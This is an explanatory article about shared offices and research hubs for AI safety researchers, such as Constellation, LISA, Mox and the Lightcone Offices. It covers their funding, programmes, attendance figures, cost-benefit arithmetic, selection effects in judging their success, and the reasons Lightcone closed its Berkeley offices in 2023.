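# Shared offices and research hubs for AI safety researchers

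## What AI safety hubs are and why they were built

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems behave in ways that nobody intended and nobody can correct in time. Much of it is technical. Researchers look inside a model to learn how it reaches an answer, test which dangerous tasks it can do, and look for training methods that make it behave as its developers want. Others work on policy, forecasting, or the security of the companies that build the models.

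AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams. The rest of the field is made up of small non-profits such as Redwood Research in Berkeley, professors and their doctoral students, individuals who live from grant to grant, and fellows. Fellows are newer researchers who work with mentors for weeks or months on funded programmes such as MATS and Astra. Many of these people either have no employer with an office or have one whose office is in another city.

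An AI safety hub is a shared workplace for AI safety researchers from several organisations, usually with meals, talks and a programme for visitors. Residents or members have ongoing access, while visitors come for days or months. Often a few anchor organisations have their main office in the hub, and their staff make up a large share of its users. When FAR AI, a research non-profit, first invited applications to FAR.Labs, its hub in Berkeley, most of the 30 or so members came from four anchor organisations.

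A hub's operator admits people according to what they work on, unlike the manager of an ordinary co-working office. Hubs also stay open year-round, while a conference ends after a few days. Constellation's *Director of Site Services*, a job notice for another Berkeley hub, presents this as an advantage because people have time to build trust and resume earlier conversations. Some hubs are not limited to AI safety, though. Trajan House in Oxford and Mox in San Francisco both admit people from the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and some of their users do work unrelated to AI.

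### The founders' reasons

Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, the team behind the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023, make the fullest case for building a hub. They argue that people who do well in MATS or a relevant PhD then find very few jobs at universities and existing organisations. Some carry on alone, and Fox and colleagues think they get less done that way, partly because nobody is there to keep them going or challenge their ideas. The help they miss can be as small as a hand with installing a package for PyTorch (the software most researchers use to build neural networks) or ten minutes with a colleague who looks for flaws in their latest idea.

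Meridian, which runs a hub in Cambridge, England, described the same difficulty in moving from knowing a lot about AI safety to working on it full-time. In April 2025 it ran a one-week programme there to help people turn a research idea into a proposal that a funder might support.

Lone researchers also lack standing, which makes it hard to attract well-known speakers or get people to come to their workshops. A building shared by several organisations can attract speakers and attendees for everyone inside. LISA's early speakers, for example, included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known academics in the field.

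New organisations face different problems. Their founders need co-founders and first hires, who Fox and colleagues point out are hard to find without a large network. They also need a legal entity before they can accept most grants, and setting one up takes time away from research. One remedy is fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers money for a project without its own legal entity. LISA planned to offer this, along with help on immigration. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) describes a similar aim for FAR AI's hub, which was to incubate early-stage organisations through knowledge sharing and mutual support.

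Privacy is another reason for a dedicated office. Some conversations in this field are about getting round a model's safeguards, or about results a company has not published, and a rented desk beside strangers is a poor place for them. Fox and colleagues listed such security concerns among the reasons a regular office does not suit the work, and said that no other office in London hosted only AI safety professionals. Keeping a hub secure takes staff, and Constellation's 2026 job notice, *Facilities Coordinator / Facilities Specialist*, included badges, cameras and visitor check-in among the duties.

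Hubs also give visitors a place to work. FAR.Labs hosts them free for up to four weeks, according to *Programs*, a page on FAR AI's site. Mox gives staff of partner organisations free access twice a month. Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting platform Metaculus, told the hub that colleagues who come to San Francisco a couple of times a month work at Mox instead of renting desks, and reliably run into people they know.

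The founders gave separate reasons for choosing their cities. According to LISA, London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. It also had many capable people who could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. The founders of Mox admired the hubs in Berkeley but wanted one across the bay in San Francisco, to bring AI safety people together with the city's technology companies.

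### Where the hubs are

These are the main hubs with signs of activity in 2026. The sizes are the operators' own figures, and they count different things.

| Hub | City | Opened | Operator | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | Berkeley | — | Constellation Institute | Five floors; 200–400 people a day |
| FAR.Labs | Berkeley | March 2023 | FAR AI | About 40 members (end of 2023) |
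| Mox | San Francisco | February 2025 | Mox | 183 members; 50–80 people on a typical day |
| LISA | London | September 2023 | Safe AI London Ltd | Several organisations and training programmes |
| Trajan House | Oxford | 2021 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Two anchor organisations, with room for three to five more |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | Singapore | Early 2025 | SASH | Planned office for up to 40 people |

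Constellation does not state its opening year on its site. Its job notice for a director of site services put attendance at over 200 people a week, while its notice for a facilities coordinator, from the same year, put it at 200 to 400 a day. Both can be true only if "over 200" is a very loose minimum.

The entries for Mox and Trajan House date from before the summer of 2026. The charity Effective Ventures opened Trajan House. The Centre for Effective Altruism has managed the building since August 2025, according to its *Trajan House current goals and updates*. LISA's operator became a registered charity in January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. LISA is still in use, and LASR Labs, a research training programme, advertised places there for the winter of 2027.

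The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) is the most unusual case. It launched as a co-working, events and community space. By September 2026 it was becoming an international research organisation, and its staff had grown from about one full-time post to ten. SASH's *Head of Operations*, another job notice, barely mentions the shared desks.

There are also smaller hubs. Meridian in Cambridge offers residencies of three to twelve months, and the latest round listed in its *Visiting Researcher* closed in January 2026. Meridian has a three-year grant of £704,607, which Open Philanthropy recommended, according to Good Ventures' *Meridian — Operating Costs* (2024). Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It also funded Trajectory Labs, which started in Toronto in January 2025 and gave more than 30 people 24-hour access.

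In *Bridge funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)*, Kyriacos proposed starting with eight desks. A March 2025 post, *Interested in working from a new Boston AI safety hub*, asked whether enough people would use a space in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to justify a lease.

### Five claims that evidence can test

The founders' reasons mostly describe what people lack. Finding out whether hubs supply it requires restating those reasons as five testable claims.

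1. Proximity creates new collaborations. The supposed mechanism is a lower search cost, meaning the time and effort it takes to find a suitable collaborator and learn what that person knows. Constellation makes the boldest version of the claim, that some papers exist only because their authors met there. To count in favour, a paper has to come from people who would not have found each other at a conference or online.

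2. Proximity moves knowledge between groups. A good deal of what a researcher knows never reaches a paper, such as which experiments failed. Joseph Miller, an engineer at FAR AI, recalls in LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers* that he could put questions directly to the author of a paper he was trying to extend. Weak ties matter here: they are links between people who seldom speak and who therefore tend to know different things. The same channels can carry shared mistakes, and critics accuse the hubs of exactly that.

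3. Hubs train newcomers. Programmes such as LASR Labs and Pivotal Research put their fellows at LISA on the theory that they learn from the people around them as well as from their mentors. The comparison that matters is with the same fellow and the same mentor, working somewhere else.

4. Hubs lower overheads. One member organisation says in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that it gained time because somebody else arranged the food and the office equipment. This is the easiest claim to check, since it is largely a matter of accounts.

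5. Hubs attract talent. Some people may enter the field, or stay in it, because there is a place to do the work. Fox and colleagues expected that some of LISA's alumni would otherwise have had careers outside AI safety. Mox plans to bring in researchers from abroad on J-1 visas, which the United States grants for cultural exchange.

A hub might save its members hours of administration every week without producing any new collaborations. It would then be a good office, but the time saved would not be a reason to fill it with AI safety researchers in particular, because a well-run office would save accountants time too.

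Providing this saving also costs money. Mox spends about $130,000 a month, with staff and the building each accounting for 35 to 40 per cent. That is roughly $710 for each of its 183 members, though the true cost per user is lower because Mox also houses private offices, fellowships and hundreds of events a year. Its revenue is about $100,000 a month, and donations have to cover the rest. At other hubs, a funder may pay for a group's access. Good Ventures, for example, lists £23,575 for the Oxford AI Safety Initiative's access fees at a shared office.

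### Why success is not proof

Hubs can cite papers, new organisations and alumni in good jobs as evidence of their value, but the people in a hub are not a random sample of the field. Fox and colleagues said that LISA would mostly admit residents with a track record of quality research or a convincing reference. That is a sensible policy for an office, though it also means the residents would probably have done well without the hub.

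A difference in results that arises because better-placed people enter a hub, and not because the hub changes them, is a selection effect. It can be surprisingly large. Suppose a city has 100 AI safety researchers. Half of them write three papers a year wherever they sit, and half write one. A hub opens with 20 desks, and its admissions panel, which likes a good record, picks 15 people from the prolific half and 5 from the other. The members write

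15 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 50 papers a year, or 2.5 each.

That leaves 80 people outside, 35 of them prolific and 45 not, and they write

35 × 3 + 45 × 1 = 150 papers a year, or about 1.9 each.

So the members look a third more productive than everyone else, even though the city would produce 200 papers a year with or without the hub.

In this toy case, comparing prolific members with prolific outsiders removes the gap. But real admissions panels know things about applicants that an analyst can't look up afterwards. LISA's founders, for example, wanted evidence of humility and curiosity, which don't appear on a publication list. If such traits also make for better research, members will outperform outsiders with identical records even if the office doesn't help them.

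Selection also affects collaborations. Two people who join a hub because of a shared interest might have written together anyway. Where most members come from a few anchor organisations, many of the papers written inside a hub are by colleagues with the same employer.

Career figures deserve the same suspicion. LASR Labs reports that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. But it seeks applicants who want to join a technical safety team within the next year, and the rate among such people would be high even without the programme. Estimating how high would require knowing what became of the applicants who just missed a place. The Singapore hub's programmes attract up to 6,000 applicants per cohort, and with that many to choose from, they should have impressive alumni even if the teaching is useless. Pivotal Research says that 70 per cent of the fellows in one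 cohort who applied for extension funding received it, but this figure leaves out the fellows who did not apply.

The bias can also make a hub look worse than it is. LISA's residents have left for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute, which its founders counted as success. Later measuring the output of only those who stayed will miss some of the strongest people. A hub that deliberately took in struggling researchers would also be underrated.

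### What each kind of evidence can show

A hub's own records are good for establishing what happened: how many people came, what it cost, which organisations started there. On overheads they may be nearly all one needs. They contain nothing about the world in which the hub never opened. Operators also tend to publish them in fundraising appeals and job notices, which are not where one expects to find bad news. (Mox is a partial exception. Its appeal for 2026 included the admission that it had raised $550,000 in its first year, against a minimum budget of $1.6 million.)

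Testimony is better evidence of how a hub affects research. Miller's account of LISA includes names and topics, so readers can see who discussed what with whom. But people cannot reliably report what they would have done without the hub, and an operator is unlikely to publish the views of someone who hated it. Some witnesses also have ties to the hub. Henry Sleight wrote that one round of MATS would not have been possible without LISA, and that several scholars in that round found collaborators there. He was in a position to know, but he also sat on LISA's advisory board.

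Observational studies of distance compare many pairs of researchers to test whether those with nearby desks or offices work together more. These studies can be very large and can show how quickly contact falls off with distance. They cannot easily show that sitting close causes people to work together, since people who intend to work together often arrange to sit together.

A natural experiment uses an outside event, such as a forced office move, to separate the effect of proximity from people's choice of neighbours. If a building closes for repairs and an administrator reassigns the rooms without considering who works with whom, selection is unlikely to explain a later rise in joint papers among new neighbours. The setting limits these studies, because the people in them are usually university scientists or company employees, and a move disrupts their work in ways unrelated to distance.

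Randomised trials let chance decide who meets or who sits where, so that the groups are alike on average at the start. They provide the strongest evidence of cause. But a trial usually tests one ingredient for a short time, and a single arranged meeting is very different from two years of shared lunches. A trial of hub membership itself would not be hard to design. An operator with more qualified applicants than desks could draw lots among them and follow both groups for a few years. One hub, Mox, has already hosted a randomised trial with 300 people on whether AI coding agents make programmers more productive.

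Comparisons of remote and in-person work address only what a shared room adds to video calls and shared documents. These comparisons are hard to interpret because remote teams can also hire people who would never move, and they often organise their work differently.

Models and simulations of how groups of researchers learn from one another come last. A model can show that an outcome is possible, and under which assumptions. For example, it can show that a group whose members all hear each other's results at once may settle too early on a wrong answer. Observation is needed to find out how often that happens among real researchers who share an office.

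## Constellation in Berkeley: its growth, users and programmes

Constellation, the largest of the AI safety hubs, began as a side project of Redwood Research, which mainly did technical safety research. Redwood explained in an early hiring notice that it had created Constellation to help longtermist organisations share knowledge and work together. Longtermists give great weight to how today's choices affect the far future. Constellation's frequent users came from two other research non-profits, the Alignment Research Center and MIRI, and from Open Philanthropy.

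By 2023, Constellation had become an expensive side project. The essay *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* put its office at about 30,000 square feet and estimated that running it accounted for $7 million of the roughly $21 million Redwood had received. In June 2023, professionals from roughly 20 organisations used the space, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* (2023).

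Redwood then turned the office into a separate charity. It gave the charity $4.34 million in grant money and other assets, according to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a summary of the charity's tax filing for 2023. Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*, which lists the charity under its present name, dates its tax exemption from January 2024. The two organisations remained linked. Cause IQ classes Constellation as a subordinate of Redwood's group. Nate Thomas co-founded Redwood and led it for two years, and Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* lists him as both chair of Redwood's board and chief executive of Constellation. He has since become an adviser to Constellation, according to The Org's *Nate Thomas*. Nicole Ross, who had led the team that runs events and visits, became interim chief executive, and in the summer of 2026 Constellation was looking for a permanent one.

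Constellation's purpose has also widened. It now lists four strategies: placing people in jobs across the field, helping founders start organisations, helping existing organisations grow, and bringing people together, which is the building's main purpose.

### How big it is

Constellation seems to have added a floor around the start of 2025. *Site Operations Lead*, a Constellation job notice, described the workspace as four floors of an office building in downtown Berkeley in a version online by February 2025, and as five floors in a version online by March. The five floors in the 2026 notice for a facilities coordinator match what Constellation has published on its own site.

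The same notice's figure of 200 to 400 people a day is harder to confirm, because Constellation's other figures are weekly. Some of the weekly figures come from job notices, including Constellation's *Senior Business Operations Generalist*. The highest come from two Constellation pages that advertise its main fellowship, *Astra Fellowship* and *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

| Date | Figure | Where it appears |
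|---|---|---|
| By February 2025 | Over 100 people a week | Constellation, job notice |
| May 2025 | Over 100 people a week | Constellation, call for visiting fellows |
| By spring 2026 | Over 300 visitors a week | Constellation, fellowship page |
| Early 2026 | Over 250 people a week | Constellation, job notice |
| Spring 2026 | Over 300 visits a week | Constellation, call for fellows |
| June 2026 | Over 200 people a week | Constellation, job notice |
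| 2026 | 200 to 400 people a day | Constellation, job notice |

One person can make several visits, so 300 visits could be 100 people who each come three times. Constellation also reuses the same paragraph about itself in its notices and occasionally changes the number, which may be why the June figure is lower than the one from earlier in the year.

If 300 people use the building in a week and each comes three days out of five, the minimum Constellation expects of its visiting fellows, then about 180 people are there on a typical day. If most of them come more often, 200 is quite plausible. A daily count of 400 would require a large event or many people whom the weekly figures leave out.

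Judging by the published minimums, the number of Constellation users at least doubled between early 2025 and 2026. The staff also grew, from 13 employees in 2023 to 49 by June 2026. A good part of the staff works in hospitality. The executive chef manages about eight people, who provide lunch and dinner every weekday.

### Who pays for it

Open Philanthropy has been the main known funder. Its grants to Constellation by name are these:

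| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $3,000,000 | Office space in Berkeley |
| April 2024 | $3,200,000 | General support |
| June 2024 | $16,750,000, in two grants | Programmes and related operating costs |

The Open Philanthropy grants total $22.95 million. Open Philanthropy described the 2024 general support as a continuation of the 2023 grant. The largest grant pays for research, workshops on AI alignment, residencies and fellowships, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*. Its date comes from *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* (2024), published by Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving. Adding the 2023 grant to the $4.34 million transferred from Redwood would probably count much of the same money twice, because Constellation was still a Redwood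 project when Open Philanthropy made that grant.

Constellation did not spend the 2024 awards at once. Its assets rose from $4.5 million at the end of 2023 to $18.3 million a year later, according to LucidoData's *Constellation Research Center Inc*. The same page lists 2024 revenue of $12.6 million, while Holdings lists $13.1 million. Both figures are well below the $19.95 million awarded that year, so some of the money was presumably due later.

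The charity also earned $1.06 million from its services in 2023, against expenses of $2.81 million. Constellation charges for desks, so much of this income was probably rent from the organisations it hosts. If so, users covered over a third of the cost, which is better evidence than testimonials that they valued the place. But many of them live on grants, some from the same funder as Constellation, and organisations may be less careful about a fee when their donor is happy for them to pay it.

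### How people get in

Organisations, and individuals who want ongoing access, use what Constellation calls general hosting. Constellation has described this as workspace available for a fee, for short or long stays, to people from non-profits, universities, AI companies, think tanks and governments whose work fits its mission. It offers ongoing access only to "select" teams and individuals.

This route is the least visible and probably matters most, because the hosted teams are there all year and are the people everyone else comes to meet.

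The Visiting Fellowship is for people who already work full-time on AI safety and live elsewhere. Constellation picks a new group each quarter, and fellows stay for three to six months while continuing their own projects. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, the programme covers travel, housing and meals and provides an office that is open day and night, but pays no stipend. Fellows must attend in person and may spend no more than six months on the programme in any two years. In its 2025 call, Constellation said that the ideal candidate already had funding, and either had a mentor or could work without one. Constellation's *Visiting Fellows* lists among the 2024 fellows Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, which studies trends in machine learning, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who worked on how liability and insurance could make AI developers more careful.

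Astra is for people who want to enter the field. Applicants to its technical stream for September 2026 went through four stages:

1. They sent a CV and at least two references, and Constellation screened the applications.
2. They took a coding test while Constellation checked the references.
3. They did sample work.
4. They had an interview.

Constellation encouraged applicants to name a referee from its network where they could. Successful applicants hear project ideas from their host organisation and choose one with a mentor. They meet the mentor and a research manager every week. The stipend is $8,400 a month, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. Most fellows work in Berkeley, though those based in Britain can use LISA, and Constellation considers remote work in rare cases. A second stream covers strategy and governance. At the end, a placement team helps fellows find jobs, and others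 advise those who would rather start an organisation.

Constellation's staff also support AI companies' fellowships. OpenAI (2026) offered fellows on its new safety programme a workspace at Constellation or the option of working remotely, and directed applicants' questions to a Constellation email address. Anthropic's fellows programme gets similar support.

Constellation runs the Generator Residency with Kairos, a non-profit, for people who plan to become programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff or founders rather than researchers. The first round ran from June to August 2026 and paid residents $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents spent the first few weeks meeting people in the building and writing project proposals. They then did a project, alone or in a group, with a budget and an experienced adviser. Some could stay for another three months.

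Founders can apply to Constellation's incubator, which offers new organisations office space, help with operations and introductions to Constellation's network. In the summer of 2026, Constellation was preparing a more ambitious version of the incubator.

Short visits are the easiest way to take part in Constellation, which says it hosts hundreds of researchers for brief stays each year. A few weeks there may be enough for a researcher who does not want to move to California. Constellation also holds weekly seminars and occasional workshops, such as a one-day event in November 2025 for people from the technology industry. Its Senior Briefings Program brings in senior decision-makers from outside the field to learn about the risks of AI.

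### What came of the programmes

Constellation reports that over 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort, selected in late 2023, now work full-time in AI safety. Their employers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Constellation does not give the size of the cohort, so 80 per cent could mean a dozen people or several dozen. In 2023 it also said that more than 15 people from earlier training programmes had gone into AI safety jobs, but did not say how many had taken part.

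Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, through Astra. There they began the scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read account of how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years, and they went on to co-found the AI Futures Project. Michael Chen worked with METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and joined its policy team straight after the fellowship. Aryan Bhatt worked under Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, where he now runs a team, and also mentors for Astra.

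In all these cases the fellowship deliberately put particular people together, which is good evidence for Astra's matching of fellows and mentors but little evidence about chance meetings at lunch. METR's early history is better evidence about the building. As a new group called ARC Evals, it used Constellation's office so that it did not have to find its own. By 2023, three of its employees and two people working there on a trial basis had come through Redwood's training programmes and hiring rounds.

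The Generator Residency's first cohort had 27 residents, and it is too early for figures on the jobs they went on to. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes their work. One resident built tools for research on the welfare of AI models, and two helped the AI Futures Project launch its next scenario. Most of the others worked on recruiting, training or placing people. Their projects included a three-day workshop for experienced professionals, a weekend for 40 champion debaters and a course in Washington for 15 technical researchers. Whether these projects help depends on what the participants do next.

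Constellation features four research papers on its site. One of them, *Subliminal Learning*, describes how a language model can pass traits to another through data seemingly unrelated to those traits. Constellation credits some papers to a meeting in its building, but does not say whether any of these four is among them. Naming the credited papers and asking their authors how they met would take an afternoon.

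### Who meets whom, and how news travels

*Open Thread 406*, a post on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, described Constellation as hosting much of the Bay Area's AI safety ecosystem. The list of Astra mentors gives some idea of who belongs to that ecosystem. Of the 11 technical mentors, five work at Redwood and three at OpenAI or Anthropic. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors, 13 work at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). A fellow may therefore well get advice from someone whose employer could later fund the fellow's project. Critics have objected to having the funder so close.

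People also move between hubs. Henry Sleight was an Astra fellow, built up MATS's programme in London and now works for Constellation. Olivia Benoit ran Meridian in Cambridge before joining Constellation to work with founders. People who move bring their contacts and working habits with them, and perhaps their opinions.

People at Constellation share a lot of news over meals. Constellation says that someone describes a project at lunch, someone else offers an idea or help, and the two are soon working together. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, says that conversations there were essential in forming his views on which dangers matter and which research to prioritise. Shaping a researcher's views is a stronger effect than teaching him a technique, and it could do harm as well as good, depending on whether the people he talked to were right.

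A 2024 exchange on Constellation's Slack, its internal messaging system, is known in detail because the visitor who started it later published it with the contributors' permission. The visitor had last spent much time in the Bay Area in September 2023 and had returned for a few weeks, partly to learn how technical AI safety had changed. Asking seemed a quicker way to find out, so the visitor posted the question to everyone on the Slack. Five people answered in nine messages.

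Readers could have learned much of what they said from papers. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that control, meaning methods for using an AI system safely even if it is trying to do harm, was on the rise. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, reported that many of the top teams had turned to sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's activity into recognisable concepts. He added that the tool had not yet beaten simpler methods in a fair test on a practical task.

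Four of the messages contained things that were harder to find out from a distance:

- One contributor mentioned unpublished work at Redwood on models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it.
- The same person thought that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were making sincere efforts to plan how they would show that a powerful system was safe.
- Another had heard rumours of failed experiments on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Nobody had published them.
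- A third guessed that the number of people at Constellation who treated information security as a top priority had perhaps doubled in a year.

The rumours of failed experiments are the most interesting item, because a hub ought to be good at spreading such knowledge. Without it, another team may waste months repeating the same experiment. But a rumour lacks details of what went wrong, and the person who passed this one on said only that it made the published successes harder to interpret.

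The exchange took place in writing, and anyone with a login could have answered from another continent, so it shows the value of belonging to the network more than the value of working in the building. Shared meals may still have helped by making people more willing to answer a visitor frankly. Three of the five contributors chose to stay anonymous when the exchange was made public, which suggests that they were more comfortable speaking inside the channel than outside it.

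In a comment after publication, a reader named three topics that nobody in the channel had raised: methods based on mathematical proof, technologies that favour defence over attack, and the risk that AI concentrates power in a few hands. One comment is weak evidence of a blind spot, but publishing is an easy way for a hub to check for one.

### The building or the people

Constellation selects participants for nearly all its programmes, so selection effects are likely. Visiting fellows already work full-time in the field, and Astra fellows have passed tests and an interview, in some cases with a reference from someone in the network. Astra also provides a mentor, a salary, a computing budget, job placement and access to the building, and the 80 per cent figure applies to the programme as a whole.

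Constellation is well placed to separate the effects of the different parts of the package. OpenAI's fellows pass one selection process and can then work in Berkeley or remotely, so Constellation could compare the two groups' later papers and jobs. The fellows who choose Berkeley may be keener or have fewer family ties, but the same panel will have judged all of them good enough.

The Visiting Fellowship makes it possible to compare each fellow's publications before and after a stay at Constellation. Fellows arrive with a job and a record of publications, stay for at most six months, and usually go home. If proximity creates collaborations, they should write more papers with people from other organisations after the visit than before it, and many of the new co-authors should be people who worked at Constellation during their stay. Differences in talent could not explain such a change, because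 each fellow is compared only with themselves, but timing might, since people are likely to apply when they have a project that needs collaborators.

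## The Lightcone Offices, their closure in 2023 and the Lighthaven campus

During Constellation's early years, Berkeley had another large shared office for AI safety researchers. A non-profit called Lightcone Infrastructure opened the Lightcone Offices in August 2021 and closed them nineteen months later, though it could probably have kept its funding. Operators rarely explain in public why they closed a hub, but Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, and his colleague Ben Pace did so in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). They had first written most of it as messages to the people working there.

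Lightcone also runs LessWrong, an online forum where many of the early arguments about AI risk appeared. The forum is the centre of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason more clearly and often worry about AI. The offices were open not just to AI safety researchers but to rationalists, effective altruists and people working on threats to humanity's survival, though the three anchor organisations all worked on AI.

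### Nineteen months in a WeWork

Lightcone did not know in 2021 whether people wanted a shared office, so it rented space from WeWork, which offers furnished offices at short notice. The office was running within three weeks. An ordinary lease would have taken longer to arrange and committed Lightcone for one or two years. Lightcone then spent about a year looking for a permanent home, and for much of that time it wanted to be able to leave within two months. Habryka estimated that the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be.

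Members paid nothing, and Lightcone provided food. The three anchor organisations were FAR AI, the start-up Encultured, and AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop. Fellows from MATS worked there for two and a half months at a time. Lightcone also ran houses where visitors to the office could book a room for up to three weeks.

During 2022 Lightcone counted how many different people opened the doors with their own keycard each week. The count left out guests, and Habryka thought that including them would raise it by 30 to 50 per cent. Roughly 100 people had more or less permanent access. Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 used the offices at some point, including those who came only for a party. These figures are little more than evidence of demand, because keycards don't record how long people stayed or whom they talked to.

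By October 2022 Habryka had written down a long list of doubts about AI safety and the people around it. The next month FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and FTX's charitable fund had given money to Lightcone.

Lightcone had meant to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel it had just bought, but Habryka decided to close it outright instead. Pace spent several weeks interviewing the leaders of the three anchor organisations and 13 other users, for about 45 minutes each, and announced the closure on 26 January 2023. The interviewees described benefits he had not known about, which made him more hopeful about building something similar in future. The office's last day was 24 March, which he thought was late enough not to disrupt the MATS mentorships. FAR AI opened its own hub,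 FAR.Labs, the same month.

### What the offices cost

Habryka gave monthly costs of $70,000 for rent, about $35,000 for food and drink and about $5,000 for contractors. He put the time of Lightcone's own staff at around $75,000 a year. That makes

($70,000 + $35,000 + $5,000) × 12 + $75,000 = $1,395,000 a year,

or about $14,000 for each of 100 people with permanent access.

Whether this was good value depends on how much more those people got done. Suppose that a researcher costs $150,000 a year in salary, taxes and other expenses, and that a funder thinks the work is worth exactly that much. The office then pays for itself if it raises the researcher's output by

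$14,000 ÷ $150,000 ≈ 9 per cent,

which is about 45 minutes in an eight-hour day. For a researcher who costs $100,000 the figure is 14 per cent, and for one who costs $250,000 it is under 6 per cent.

The answer also changes with the assumptions about the office. All the rows below use the $150,000 researcher.

| Assumption | Cost a year | Cost per person | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published costs, 100 people | $1.40 million | $14,000 | 9% |
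| The same, with rent at the level Habryka thought necessary | $1.12 million | $11,200 | 7% |
| Published costs, but only 50 people use the office regularly | $1.40 million | $27,900 | 19% |
| Habryka's later estimate of the total cost, 100 people | $1.85 million | $18,500 | 12% |

The last row comes from an exchange on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. A commenter multiplied the monthly figures by 18 months and got about $2.1 million. Habryka replied that the true total was closer to $3 million.

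Most of the gap comes from a second floor, which Lightcone rented for five or six months at about $70,000 a month. That adds $350,000 to $420,000. The food bill also rose in those months, and if it doubled, it added roughly another $200,000. The offices were open for more than 19 months, not 18, which adds over $100,000. Habryka had also left out the furniture, which he put at about $136,000, though he expected to reuse half of it. Together these items bring the total to roughly $3 million. (Some commenters used a figure of $185,000 a month, or $2.2 million a year, but that is a slip. It counts the annual cost of staff time as if it were monthly.)

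The number of regular users matters more than any of this, but Lightcone's published totals do not establish it, because people with keycards did not necessarily come in four days a week.

The break-even gain may also be too high, because members would have needed a desk and lunch anyway. If a member would otherwise have rented a desk for $500 a month, the office saved $6,000 a year, and only the remaining $8,000 has to come from better work. The required gain then falls to about 5 per cent.

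Even if the offices were worth their cost, the money might have done more good elsewhere. A LessWrong commenter assumed that the offices held 30 full-time workers who would be a third less productive without them. The offices would then add ten person-years of work a year, worth $1.5 million at $150,000 each, which is slightly more than the published cost. But the commenter thought that $185,000 a month could pay for the salaries, lodging and offices of 50 people in Europe who would otherwise not be working on AI risk at all. At the same cost per person, the correct monthly figure of about $116,000 would support 31 people, still three times the gain from the offices.

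Pace doubted the 31 would achieve much. In his experience, people given free money try to please the donor, but getting them to do specific, difficult things is far harder. He thought free offices were worthwhile only where good teams were already working. The comparison therefore depends on whether an extra month from an established researcher is worth more than three months from a new one, and neither side had data on that.

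### Why Lightcone closed them

Pace wrote that cost had little to do with the decision to close the offices, and that he expected Open Philanthropy would have kept paying for them. He mostly thought the offices were worth running but wanted to do something better with his time, while Habryka was no longer sure they did any good.

Habryka had initially assumed that the people in the offices were roughly on track to solve important problems, and that helping them work faster was therefore valuable. The fraud at FTX weakened his trust in them. He saw it as an extreme case of habits he recognised elsewhere in effective altruism, including a lax attitude to honesty and a readiness to excuse harmful actions by their expected results.

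His doubts about AI safety went further back. People worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought this had brought dangerous AI closer. He also suspected that much safety research was hard to distinguish from research that simply makes AI more capable. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He guessed that this work had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and so attracted a lot of investment.

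These complaints are about one community and would not apply to an office of cancer researchers. But they call into question the break-even calculation's assumption that each researcher's work is worth at least what it costs. If some of the work does harm, making the people who do it 9 per cent more productive means 9 per cent more harm. An operator that admits a wide range of people has little control over which kind of work it speeds up. Habryka said that Lightcone had been doing things that "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us".

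Status was a separate worry, because a free office with good food attracts more people than it can hold and someone has to choose among them. Pace described three tests for admission. People could qualify because Lightcone respected their work on reducing the risks to humanity, or because they were in good standing in the movement, for example because they were widely read or had a large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Lightcone kept out people who had broken important norms or whom many others would find very unpleasant to work near.

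In the last year, Pace had based most of his choices on good standing, even though he respected it less and less. He thought many newcomers wanted an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. One user told him it was often impossible to know whether a newcomer cared about some research or was working out how to get rewarded.

Habryka felt pressure to exclude interesting but socially awkward people. He gave in, and later said this was probably "a terrible mistake". He also wrote that the arrival of Lightcone and Constellation, along with more money, had made the movement's inner circles worse, and that he had worried about being left out of them. If the founder of one of the two offices worried about this, people with less standing probably worried more.

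Any selective hub has this problem to some extent, because membership becomes a mark of status even if the operator doesn't intend it. Who gets in depends on the community. In this one, good standing depended partly on a couple of large funders, so admitting people in good standing reinforced those funders' judgement. Habryka had also heard from researchers who said they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley, though he did not know whether their work showed it.

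Pace's third complaint was that he had seen few new joint projects in the offices, except between people who already had a long history. He had hoped that members would put effort into one another's development, but mostly they did not. The exceptions he named included Alex Mennen's series of mathematics talks and the teams working on shard theory, an account of how a learning system comes to have values. He thought part of the problem was that an office covers only people's working hours, not their social lives.

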